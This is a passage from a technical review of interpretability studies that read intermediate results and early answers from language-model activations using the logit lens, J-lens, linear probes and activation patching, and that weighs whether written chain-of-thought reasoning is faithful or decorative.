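| Second | other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 tokens above which the logit lens finds the first number account for nearly the whole effect, while more than three times as many other tokens account for very little of it. This strongly suggests that the logit lens finds the places that matter. It's weaker evidence that the model uses the number itself, because the transplant replaces everything that later tokens can read above those 12 tokens. That may include the element's name, which the model could use to look up the number again.

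The low rate of complete swaps also limits what we can conclude. In Gemma, replacing one cell above the city's name usually changed the answer to the new capital, so that cell largely determined the answer, while the dots in DeepSeek only contribute to it. One likely reason is that the last token still attends directly to the target's question, so it gets information about two different problems. The 28% of equations that ended in some other number fit this explanation.

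### Finding values nobody has listed

All the readings so far looked for a value that the researchers had worked out beforehand. Someone who wants to monitor a model usually doesn't know what to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that starts from the activations alone:

1. Run the model and save the activation from every cell above the filler.
2. Apply the logit lens to the cells in the upper half of the model, layers 30–60, to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
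3. For each cell and token, subtract the average probability that the token has in that cell across all examples of the task. Keep the 30 tokens with the largest differences.
4. Add up each token's differences over all cells and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
5. Give this list, with the totals, to another language model, the judge, and ask which number, pair of numbers or concept the first model was thinking about.

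Subtracting the average lowers the scores of tokens that appear whatever the question is. Suppose the word "filler" has a probability of 0.30 in some cell, and its average there is 0.29. If "77" has a probability of 0.06 against an average of 0.01, the differences are 0.01 and 0.05, so "77" ranks higher. Adding the differences across cells then favours values that are weak but persistent. A token with a difference of 0.02 in each of 30 cells totals 0.6, more than a token with a difference of 0.5 in a single cell and zero elsewhere.

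The subtraction can also remove what the researcher is looking for. When the filler consists of numbers, those numbers have high averages, so an intermediate result that matches one of them loses most of its score. For sums of two facts with ten dots as filler, subtracting the averages raised the success rate of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74% to 82%. With counting as filler, it reduced how often a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had both numbers among its ten best guesses, from 91% to 79%. The subtraction also requires a batch of similar questions with different intermediate results. The researchers had hundreds for each task, but someone monitoring a single unusual conversation might have none.

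The judge saw neither the question nor the model's answer. One of its lists began with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and 93, with 5 and "Np" a little further down. The atomic number of boron is 5 and that of neptunium (Np) is 93, so the question presumably asked for the sum of the two numbers.

The next table shows how often the pipeline found the intermediate result in questions that the model answered correctly. Without a judge, the result had to be among the top two tokens of the right kind (numbers or words). With a judge, it had to be among the judge's top two guesses. For the sum of two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two. For the equations, the intermediate result was the middle variable (da in the example).

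| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The rates range from 35% to 85% without a judge and from 82% to 94% with Sonnet as the judge. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. For the sum of two facts, the two atomic numbers must take the top two places, so a single other number ahead of either one counts as a failure. In DeepSeek's failures, the first atomic number was still in the list in 93% of cases and the second in 77%, typically in third place. The numbers ahead of them were often the sum or a value one away from the right one. A judge given the whole list can identify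 one number as the sum of two others.

The rest of the gap comes from the words in the list. When the researchers removed everything except numbers, Sonnet's success rate on DeepSeek's sums fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as with no judge. When they instead kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the rate fell to 39% for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects numbers already in the list rather than generating them.

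This seems too strong. With the correct numbers removed, Sonnet still named both of them in more than a quarter of cases, so it must have inferred them, most likely from the elements' names. The activations may have copied these names from the question. If Sonnet reads "boron" and answers 5, that doesn't show that DeepSeek had retrieved the number. For sums of two facts, the rates without a judge are therefore safer evidence of what DeepSeek had computed, even though the top-two rule makes them too low.

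The equations avoid the problem because their variable names are arbitrary. The token list therefore contains no helpful words, and the judges added almost nothing to the 82% found without them. Chance can't explain the 82% either. When Brauer and colleagues compared each problem's middle value with the token list from a different problem, the value was among the top five numbers in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 95% for the correct list.

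### Partial computation

In these experiments, a calculation can be unfinished in two senses. The model can retrieve the facts it needs but fail to combine them, or a given layer can hold one step of a calculation whose later steps form only in higher layers.

Brauer and colleagues found the first case by running the pipeline on wrong answers. The table shows how often the pipeline without a judge returned each value for sums of two facts, with ten dots as filler.

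| Model and answer | Both numbers in top two | Correct sum in top two | Correct sum in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right | 34% | 22% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 55% | 2% | 15% |
| Kimi K2, right | 72% | 11% | 46% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 82% | 1% | 14% |

When the models answered wrongly, they had both atomic numbers available, but the correct sum was mostly missing. The atomic numbers were even easier to find than in correct answers, probably because the sum no longer competed with them for the top two places. The researchers describe this as a failure to combine the facts. But the models did answer with a number, and the search covered only the correct sum, so they may have added the two numbers and got the wrong result.

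On questions about capitals, the models sometimes failed at an earlier step, apparently because they never retrieved the city and so had no name to take the letter from. The capital's name was among the top two words for 58% of DeepSeek's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, and for 58% and 42% of Kimi's. The readings can thus distinguish failing to retrieve the city from failing to take the right letter from its name, which look the same in the answers.

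The second case needs no error at all. For the equations that DeepSeek answered correctly, the pipeline found the successive values at very different rates:

| Value | In the example | In top two | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given number | 51 | 2% | 51% |
| First product | 102 | 11% | 64% |
| Middle variable | 81 | 82% | 97% |
| Second product | 243 | 61% | 93% |
| Answer | 164 | 22% | 80% |

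The only value stated in the prompt is the hardest to find, so the pipeline isn't just copying the input. The high rates for 81 and 243 show that DeepSeek usually follows the steps as written rather than taking the shortcut through 6ab − 142. The rate for 102 may be low because the model computes 2ab − 21 in one step, or because it holds 102 only briefly or in layers below those the pipeline reads.

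When the middle variable wasn't the top number, the top number was the second product in 67% of cases and the answer in 14%. The pipeline adds up readings from many layers, so a single list can contain several stages of the same calculation. If 81 appears in a single cell without 164, the later steps may just not have happened yet. To conclude that the model stopped there, a researcher would have to follow the values up to the last layer on a problem that the model got wrong. Brauer and colleagues break down the wrong answers for the three tasks that involve facts but not for the equations, so their breakdown doesn't show at which step the model fails on the equations.

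## Final answers that can be read before the reasoning is written

In the filler experiments, the model had to answer without writing any steps. If the prompt ends with "Think step by step" instead, the model can work out the answer in the text that follows, but it may already find it while reading the question. To check, a researcher lets the model write its reasoning and answer, then looks for that answer in the cells above the prompt, which the later reasoning can't affect.

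Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to think step by step about the capital of the country that has the Sydney Opera House. They chose a landmark outside the capital so that a lens couldn't find the right answer by returning the landmark's city. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens from layer 27. The model wrote "Australia" only later, in its reasoning.

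### Four hundred questions in Gemma

They then ran the same check on 100 questions of each of four types. Retrieval questions needed one fact, such as a capital or a piece of school science. Multi-hop questions were about the country where a celebrity was born. Serial questions required several successive steps, either to deduce whether a statement is true or to track a changing situation. In ordering puzzles, the model had to use clues to put objects in order.

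Only the 258 questions that the model answered correctly were counted. An answer was readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any token position before the reasoning. The same rule applied to a wrong answer of the same kind, such as Lisbon when the correct answer was Madrid. If there were several such wrong answers, the rule applied to the highest-ranked one.

| Type | Answered correctly | Answer ranked first, logit lens | Answer ranked first, J-lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
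|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The retrieval result is clear but not very surprising, since a question about one fact has no real steps to write out. The multi-hop result is better evidence about reasoning, though 43% of 44 questions is only 19. The serial result is harder to interpret because some of the answers were truth values. If most of the correctly answered deductions were true, a lens that always returned "True" would score well, and the wrong answer would rarely come first.

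In the ordering puzzles, the lens returned wrong answers more often than the right one, probably because the scoring counts several wrong objects against one right one. A lens that picked one of four objects at random would return a wrong one three times as often as the right one, which is roughly the ratio in the table. Gemma seems to solve these puzzles only as it writes.

The J-lens found the answers at a median of layer 24, one or two layers before the logit lens. Its lead was much smaller than for the unstated state in two-hop questions, presumably because a final answer is closer to something the model is about to say.

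### Yes-or-no answers at the last token

Instead of searching every cell, Cox and colleagues read only the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:", using the yes/no directions described earlier. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the Battle of Iwo Jima
- whether an action is socially acceptable
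- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a statement fits a set of clues about the order of some objects

For each task, they learned the direction from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. They randomised whether A or B meant "yes", so the direction couldn't simply stand for a letter.

They report the AUC, the probability that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random question it will answer "no". Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They also replaced the model's reasoning with dots, or with a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer, and recorded how often the final answer changed. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

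| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answer changed, dots | Answer changed, false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | none | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Ordering clues | 10 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Unless many of the model's errors were unparseable responses, the direction predicts its mistakes too. Gemma 2 2B judged 81% of the social questions correctly, so a direction that tracked only the correct answer, or some property of the question that goes with it, would have an AUC of roughly 0.81. The measured AUC was 0.996.

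When Cox and colleagues applied the unembedding to the direction, the top words tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for questions about anachronisms, so the direction probably doesn't stand for the word "yes" or "no". They think it captures a judgement about the question, from which the answer follows.

One way to test whether the direction affects the answer is to add it, at increasing strengths, to the activation of every token the model writes. In every model and task, this changed the answer more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The random vector also changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if a disrupted model guesses between two options.

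Some of the steered reasoning looks like rationalisation. One model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accepted a false sentence about him. Another restated that limes are the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that such responses show more than a general breakdown. But when they had a language model classify a random sample of 200 responses whose answers had changed, 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, so breakdown was common.

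Because the steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, it shows that the direction can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the judgement already present at the colon normally does so. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering had almost no more effect than a random vector. The AUC was also considerably lower than in the other models, except for anachronisms.

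### Word problems

Arithmetic word problems gave the opposite result. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B on grade-school problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must find her daily income. The model solved 24% of such problems when it answered directly and 95% with a chain of thought.

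They trained linear probes to detect the final answer, the numbers in the problem, its operators and the names in its story. When the model answered directly, they read the activation at the token just before the answer. The probe for the final answer performed at chance at layer 40 of 80 and reached 93% accuracy at the last layer. When they asked the model to reason first, they read the activation at the last token before the reasoning. The probes for the answer and for the problem's numbers stayed close to chance at every layer of that token. The names became harder to decode from layer 22 onward, as they did in direct answering, so the model had begun to process the problem but had apparently not gathered its numbers.

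The 93% result shows that these probes can detect an answer when the model has one. But Qu and Gomes looked at only one of the token positions before the reasoning, so the answer could have been present in the activations at the words of the problem. The model can also solve only about a quarter of these problems without writing out its reasoning. For most of the others, it probably had no correct answer before it started writing.

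### Task, answer format or readout

The three studies used different tasks, kinds of answer and readouts. The choice of position can't explain the whole disagreement, because Cox and colleagues got the opposite result from Qu and Gomes even though both studies read activations at the end of the prompt, using directions learned from examples.

There is good evidence that how well an answer can be read early depends on the task. Ordering puzzles from the same collection, BIG-Bench Hard, gave the weakest early readings in both the Gemma study and the yes/no study, even though the models, methods and answer formats differed. Within the yes/no study, which used one method and format throughout, early readings were also weaker on the two tasks where reasoning helped most. But the relation isn't exact. Reasoning helped about as much with sports as with ordering, yet the sports answers were much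 easier to predict.

The answer format probably matters too. On ordering puzzles, naming the right object was at chance, while the yes/no version reached an AUC of 0.69–0.88. A model can sometimes judge a single statement without working out the whole order. For example, in the puzzle about limes, one of the clues is identical to the statement it must judge. Yes/no answers also need only one direction for all questions, whereas word problems have many possible numerical answers. An AUC of 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence that the model has solved the problem than "Canberra" ranking first in the entire vocabulary.

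Making the model answer early removes the readout from the comparison. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, had three distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a full chain of thought, then cut it off at different points and asked for the answer immediately. On grade-school problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese, the models were right about 20% of the time with none of the chain. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, they almost never answered correctly when the chain was cut early. Both sets of problems have numbers as answers, and the models and procedure were the same, so the difference is most likely due to the difficulty of the problems.

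Liu and colleagues also found that many correct early answers came before the answer appeared in the visible part of the chain. They infer that the chain mainly puts into words what the model has already computed. This doesn't follow, because accuracy rose steadily as they revealed more of the chain. In Janet's problem, once the model has written that nine eggs are left, it only needs to double nine. It can then give 18 before 18 appears in the text, but most of the calculation is already written out.

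### When arithmetic happens during the chain

Results from multi-step arithmetic suggest that whether the answer can be read early depends both on whether the model could have given it directly and on whether it is about to write out the steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used short artificial problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The chain of thought restates the equations and derives B = 5 and then A = 6.

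Kudo and colleagues trained linear probes to find when each variable's value first becomes decodable. If the model solved the problem while reading it, both 5 and 6 should be decodable from the activations on the prompt. If it solved the problem while writing, each value should become decodable only during the chain. The probes indicated that the models had not derived the answer when they read the input, and that they computed the intermediate values and the answer as they wrote the chain. Separate experiments on how strongly the chain affects the final answer supported the same conclusion. They conclude that the written chains can be regarded as faithful reflections of the model's internal computation.

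This fits the difference in timing that Brauer and colleagues saw in DeepSeek V3 with and without written reasoning. So the same model can do the same kind of arithmetic at different times, depending on what it is asked to write.

One possible explanation is that models look up facts whenever they read a name, whether or not they need them yet, but carry out a calculation only where the result is needed. "Canberra" would then be readable above a question about Sydney, while the answer to Janet's problem would not be readable before the reasoning. This is speculative, and the Gemma results for serial questions don't fit it well, since those answers were often readable early without being facts that the model could look up. The artificial problems in the Kudo study are also far simpler and more regular than most reasoning. (Merin's nearly identical prompts allow a stricter test of the same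 question.)

### From an early answer to decorative reasoning

It is tempting to conclude from an early answer that the written reasoning is decorative, meaning that the model had already decided and the steps made no difference. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The final answer can be decoded from the activations on the prompt.
2. What the method decodes is a settled answer, rather than a guess or something associated with the answer.
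3. The written reasoning would not change that answer, whatever it said.
4. The model takes its final answer from those early activations and not from the text it has written.

The experiments above support the first premise for factual questions and for many yes/no judgements. The second premise is much harder to establish. Suppose a model's first guess on a set of yes/no questions is right 75% of the time, and that it then reasons carefully and always reaches the correct answer. A perfect reading of the guess would match the final answer in 75% of cases, even though the reasoning determined the final answer in all of them.

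Zahedi and colleagues kept only the questions where Gemma's final answer was correct, which makes revisions even harder to notice. If the reasoning led Gemma away from a correct early answer, they excluded the question. If the reasoning corrected a wrong early answer, they counted the question as one where the final answer wasn't readable early. The wrong answers they tested rarely ranked first, but Gemma could have started with one they didn't test.

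An early reading can also predict whether the reasoning will succeed, even when the reading contains no answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activation at the last token of mathematics prompts to predict whether the model's chain of thought would end in a correct answer. It was right 60–76% of the time, against 50% by chance. BERT, a language model given only the text, was right 54–69% of the time, so some of the signal comes from how hard the question looks. On sets of problems where Llama 3.1 8B was right half the time with a chain of thought, it solved only 9–26% without one, so in most cases the classifier cannot have been detecting an answer that the model was ready to give.

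The third premise, that the reasoning couldn't change the answer, is false for at least one of the tasks where the early answer is easiest to read. For anachronisms, the yes/no direction predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 14% of the answers. Yet false reasoning changed more than half of them in every model. The models didn't need to write the reasoning to reach their answer, but they often followed it when it contradicted that answer. The reasoning was closer to decorative for social judgements, where false reasoning changed only 10–38% of the answers. In sports, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers even when the reasoning was missing rather than false.

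In the test with dots, an unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model had formed it by the end of the prompt. After the dots, the model processes the words that introduce its answer, and it can still compute while doing so. This may be why removing the reasoning rarely changed answers to the ordering puzzles, even though early readings for those puzzles were poor.

To assess the fourth premise, one would have to separate two routes that usually lead to the same answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey on multi-step reasoning, reports that models often run several reasoning pathways in parallel while they write a chain of thought. An early answer and a written derivation could each be enough to produce "Canberra", in which case neither is simply decorative.

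A direct test would replace the early answer only in the activations on the prompt, for instance by swapping "Canberra" for another capital, and then let the model reason freely. If the final answer changed while the reasoning still argued for Canberra, that would suggest the written reasoning did not determine the answer. If the reasoning changed too, the early answer would have shaped the argument. If nothing changed, the model would not have used the early answer, at least not in the form that the edit replaced. Zahedi and colleagues propose this kind of experiment but did not run it, and the yes/no study applied its steering to the tokens after the prompt.

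### When the readable answer is not the one given

Even when a model answers immediately, its answer may differ from the one a researcher can decode from its activations. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same count every time, typically 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

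The activations contained much better information. Linear probes at the word's last token predicted the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words outside their training data. They succeeded whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost before that point.

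Datta and colleagues say that the models compute the correct count and that later layers suppress it. The probe results don't establish that the models compute the count, because here too a linear probe could do the adding itself from a record of the letters in each piece of the word.

The evidence for suppression comes from applying the logit lens to prompts that the model got wrong and tracking the probability of its answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its multilayer perceptron by another 8. But the gap must end up positive when the model answers wrongly, and it can widen without any suppression. If the wrong answer's probability rose from 10% to 45% while the correct answer's rose from 10% to 30%, the gap would grow by 15 points even though the correct answer had become three times as likely.

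Activation patching provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers copied the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a prompt that the model answered correctly into a run on an altered prompt. This moved the model's preference away from the first prompt's correct count by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. That head appears to push the model away from the correct answer, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure.

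## What a successful reading does not prove

Decoding the right value from a model's activations does not prove that the model computed the value or used it. Datta and colleagues decoded the right letter count and concluded that the model computes it, and people could draw the same conclusion from most successful readings. But the match may be luck. The value may also score well only because it resembles another word, or because a trained probe has reconstructed it from numbers that the model merely copied. Even if the model did compute the value, the cell that holds it may have no effect on the answer.

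### Matches by chance

A 20-token prompt gives a 34-layer model such as Gemma-3-4B-it 680 cells. Suppose a value counts as found if it matches in any cell, and a wrong value has a 1% chance of matching in each one. If the cells were independent, the chance of no match at all would be

0.99^680 = exp(680 × ln 0.99) = exp(−6.83) ≈ 0.001

The wrong value would therefore match somewhere 99.9% of the time, and in about seven cells on average.

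The cells in a real readout aren't independent, because each activation depends on the one in the layer below and on activations at earlier token positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured how often the J-lens's top word persists across nearby tokens. In Claude's middle layers, it persisted more often than it would if the positions were shuffled.

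False matches therefore tend to cluster. If all 34 cells in a column always matched or failed together, there would be only 20 independent chances of a false match, and the probability of at least one would fall to 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. The real probability depends on how strongly the cells are correlated, which can't be worked out from the 1% rate. Because of this clustering, seeing a word in ten adjacent layers is not much stronger evidence than seeing it in one.

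The error rate also varies across layers and token positions. The wrong states never entered the J-lens's top five at Gemma's city tokens, but at the last token Zahedi and colleagues found them in the top five for up to 16% of the questions at a single layer.

Scoring matched wrong values over the same grid avoids this calculation, because each wrong value has the same number of chances as the right one, with the same dependence between cells. For the Dallas question, one could record the best rank that each of the 50 states reaches anywhere in the grid. If the activations held no information about the right state, it would rank highest among the 50 in about 2% of prompts. In a set of 25 questions, we would expect an average of 0.5 successes by luck, and five or more would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such sets.

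Searching for "Texas" in prompts about other states would show whether the name ranks highly regardless of the prompt. The baseline must also reflect how often each value is correct. In an early test by Merin, a probe correctly named the last digit of the largest number in a question 40.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common digit would have scored exactly the same, even though there are ten possible digits.

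Picking the best layer after seeing the results is another way to benefit from luck. Zahedi and colleagues reported their country and company swaps at the best layer. To check how much this had helped, they repeatedly chose the layer using a random half of the examples and scored the other half. The rates changed by at most 5 percentage points. Readings can be checked the same way.

### Words that resemble each other

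If Texas outranks the other 49 states, the activation depends on Dallas. That doesn't show that the model has identified the state, because a city's name can indicate its state or country before the model has computed anything. For cities in 25 countries, Merin found that the input embeddings of a city's name alone predicted its country 38% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises a related objection to experiments that swap a bridge entity. One of its examples is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model could connect champagne with a general French quality, separately work out that the answer is a capital city, and add the two together to get Paris. Its activations would score well for "France", which shares the French quality, even though the model never identified the country as a step.

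An example with four invented perpendicular directions of length 1 shows how this would work: French, Japanese, country and capital. Let France be French + country, Japan be Japanese + country, Paris be French + capital, and Tokyo be Japanese + capital. The activation contains only French + capital. The table gives its dot product with each word before and after swaps that use the formula from the Gemma experiments with a strength of 2.

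| | France | Japan | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any swap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| France swapped for Japan | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Paris swapped for Tokyo | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

France ranks above Japan even though the activation contains nothing about countries. Swapping France for Japan then changes the top word from Paris to Tokyo. Both the reading and the swap succeed, although the model never identified the country as an intermediate step.

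The vectors for France and Paris may just overlap, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. This is the simpler form of the objection, already raised for "spider" and "8".

Either way, swapping the answer should work at least as well as swapping the country, as it does in the table. In Claude's middle layers, however, swapping the intermediate result worked significantly better than swapping the answer. According to the review, this makes the objection unlikely to be right, which seems a good reply for the trials it covers. But the Anthropic team compared the two swaps only on trials in which swapping the intermediate result had already produced the intended answer, so the comparison doesn't explain the trials in which that swap failed.

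The reply also doesn't hold for every model. When the reviewer's group tested Qwen 3.6 27B on two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are linearly related. That may well be true, but it would make a successful swap of France in Qwen weak evidence of two hops. The high swap rates in Gemma leave a similar gap in the evidence, because Zahedi and colleagues swapped states and cities at the city's token but not capitals.

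The objection doesn't apply when the intermediate result doesn't resemble the answer. In one prompt, Claude saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, then learned that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. At the final full stop, the J-lens returned words for repeating in the happy version and words for switching in the sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies. When the researchers swapped the corresponding directions between the prompts, Claude's choice flipped in both cases. "Switch" can't simply resemble "B", because it would have meant A if the previous choice had been B.

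### Traces of the prompt

When the result is a number, a trained probe can also calculate it from copies of the inputs, if the activation holds them. Merin found such copies at the prompt's last token, using 137 sets of the near-identical word problems described earlier. In the smaller Ouro model, comparing activations within these sets recovered the copied digit with 92–97% accuracy, even though the variation within a set was only 5–7% of the variation between questions. Probes given one prompt at a time mostly missed these digits, reaching at most 52% accuracy even with about 45,000 training questions.

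The activation also held details that were irrelevant to the answer. When Merin added an unrelated sentence about a park with 43 red benches, the same method recovered the number with 96–100% accuracy and the colour with 99–100% in the smaller Ouro model. Changing that number altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of the sets.

### Copied, mixed or computed

Merin proposes five questions to tell a computed value from copies or mixtures of the inputs. One of his word problems gives Maya 30 stickers, has a friend give her 30 more, and then has her use 13 on a card. The answer is a + b − c = 47, and the intermediate result is a + b = 60. To test whether a model computes it, he varies the numbers together and asks:

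1. **Is it more than copies?** Merin trains the same kind of probe on the digits themselves instead of the activations. Its accuracy is the *copy ceiling*, the best a linear probe could do with separate records of a and b. A probe on the activations has to beat it.
2. **Does it follow the operation?** If the friend takes stickers instead of giving them, the problem needs a − b. The activation should favour a + b in one version and a − b in the other.
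3. **Is it more than mixing?** A model can blend two numbers in a way that makes many combinations readable. Merin built artificial activations with copies and random mixtures but no intermediate result, and required real activations to score clearly higher.
4. **Does it rank first?** The intermediate result should be easier to read than other combinations of the inputs. Merin reports this comparison but doesn't base his verdict on it.
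5. **Is it used?** He replaces the part of the activation that represents a + b with the same part from another problem, an edit he calls a *clamp*. He first removes the directions that represent copied numbers, since the edit could otherwise act through them.

The copy ceiling works because a linear probe can only add a contribution from each number. If the activation holds separate records of a and b, the probe's score for any value has the form F(a) + G(b). Such a probe can't separate even sums from odd ones. It would have to give high scores to even + even and odd + odd, and low scores to even + odd and odd + even, but the first two scores always have the same total as the last two.

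For the question about the operation, Merin groups the problems by their value of a + b and measures how much of the variation between activations this grouping explains, after removing the copies and the answer. He does the same for a − b. Call these shares V(a+b) and V(a−b). Then

D₊ = V(a+b) − V(a−b), for problems where the friend gives stickers

D₋ = V(a−b) − V(a+b), for problems where the friend takes them

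I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the model always favours differences, D₋ rises and D₊ falls by the same amount, so the effect cancels out in their average, I. In the smaller Ouro model, the shares were 0.006 and 0.004 in the first version of the problems, and 0.001 and 0.008 in the second. This gives D₊ = 0.002, D₋ = 0.007 and I = 0.0045. Dividing I by 0.007, the average share of the combination the problem needs, gives about 0.64. This passes the threshold of 0.30 that Merin had set. The highest ratio in 420 sets of artificial activations was 0.19.

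This reading came from the tens digit of the answer, just before the model wrote the units digit. The test was inconclusive before the answer began. The positive result has two possible explanations. The model may have computed 60 and subtracted 13, or it may have reached 47 another way and then added 13 back. Both produce 60, so finding 60 in the activations can't distinguish them. The clamp changed the written digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Merin considers this effect too small to settle whether the model uses the value.

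### Controls with a known answer

A very strict test might reject values that a model does compute, so Merin tried the tests on a case where he knew the correct result. He used the kind of problem that Kudo and colleagues had studied, in which b is calculated from two given numbers, and a is calculated from b and a third number. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a short chain, such as "b = 5, a = 6".

The model must have b's value available one token before it writes b. Clamping b at that position made the model write the other problem's b in 61% of pairs, and clamping random directions never did. Clamping b at the position of its written digit changed a, four tokens later, in 81% of pairs. These controls are fairly easy, since b is the next token in the first and the current token in the second.

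The original test for the operation compared how accurately probes could read a + b and a − b. It failed its control because it did not detect that b followed the operation, even one token before the model wrote it. The activation identified the pair of inputs so precisely that a probe could read any function of the pair, including four random ones, with 99–100% accuracy, so the correct function could not score noticeably higher than the others. High probe accuracy may therefore show only that the activation distinguishes every pair of inputs.

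Merin replaced accuracy with the shares of variance described above and fixed the new test before trying it on fresh problems. It passed in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with no false positives in 420 new artificial sets. It did less well in small transformers that he trained to compute a value without writing it. There, the test gave a positive result wherever the value was present, whether or not the model used it there, and also in one of 270 artificial sets without the value. By contrast, the clamp found the value only at the token where the model used it, in all five models.

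The most useful control for unwritten results uses the two-hop prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Merin tested 1,038 cities for which Qwen2.5-7B knew the country and its capital. Merin replaced parts of the activation after layers 8, 12 and 16 with the same parts from a prompt about a city in another country. The table shows how often the model then answered with the other country's capital.

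| Part replaced | City's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 85% | 0% |
| Country, with the city name's directions removed | 79% | 0% |
| City name's directions | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

A separate readout identified the country with 92–100% accuracy at the prompt's last token from layer 12 onwards. The country was just as readable there as at the city's token, but replacing it at the last token had no effect. Texas in Gemma showed the same pattern, but the evidence here is stronger because even replacing the whole activation changed nothing. The clamp's success here doesn't guarantee that it would detect the value of b in arithmetic, which is much fainter than a country.

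### The retest of Kudo and colleagues

Merin then returned to Kudo and colleagues' claim that models compute such values only while writing the chain of thought. A standard probe read b correctly 64% of the time before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, which might suggest that the model had already computed b.

Clamping b changed the b that the model wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after Merin removed the copied digit's directions. Swapping the copied digit alone changed it in 96%, as often as replacing the whole activation, so the model was evidently using the input. The test for the operation was inconclusive, so Merin couldn't establish whether b was present before the chain.

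Direct answers allowed a clearer test. Suppose one problem has b = 3 + 2 and a = 1 + b, and another has b = 3 + 1 and a = 2 + b, so the answer to both is 6. Replacing the first problem's b with the second's, which is 4, would change the first answer to 1 + 4 = 5. Neither problem has that answer on its own, so getting 5 would be a clear sign that the model had carried b separately.

Merin replaced the activations in every layer at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the token of the number that differed, such as the 2 in 3 + 2, produced that answer in 88–90%. So the model reads the inputs from their own tokens and doesn't carry b separately past its equation.

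The same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs with different answers. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. The model may therefore carry a weak early version of the answer, or b combined with the other number.

For direct answers, the results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about the intermediate value, at least for single-digit problems in one of their nine models. A probe couldn't have shown this, because it read b with up to 58% accuracy at the prompt's last token, where replacing the whole activation had no effect on the answer.

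### What carries over to lenses and embeddings

Merin tested trained probes, so not all of this applies to the logit lens or embedding similarity. The finding that a readable value can have no effect does apply, since the prompt's last token had no effect on the capital regardless of how it was read. The ambiguity in Maya's problem also applies, because we can't tell from a lens reading of 60 whether the model computed it before or after 47.

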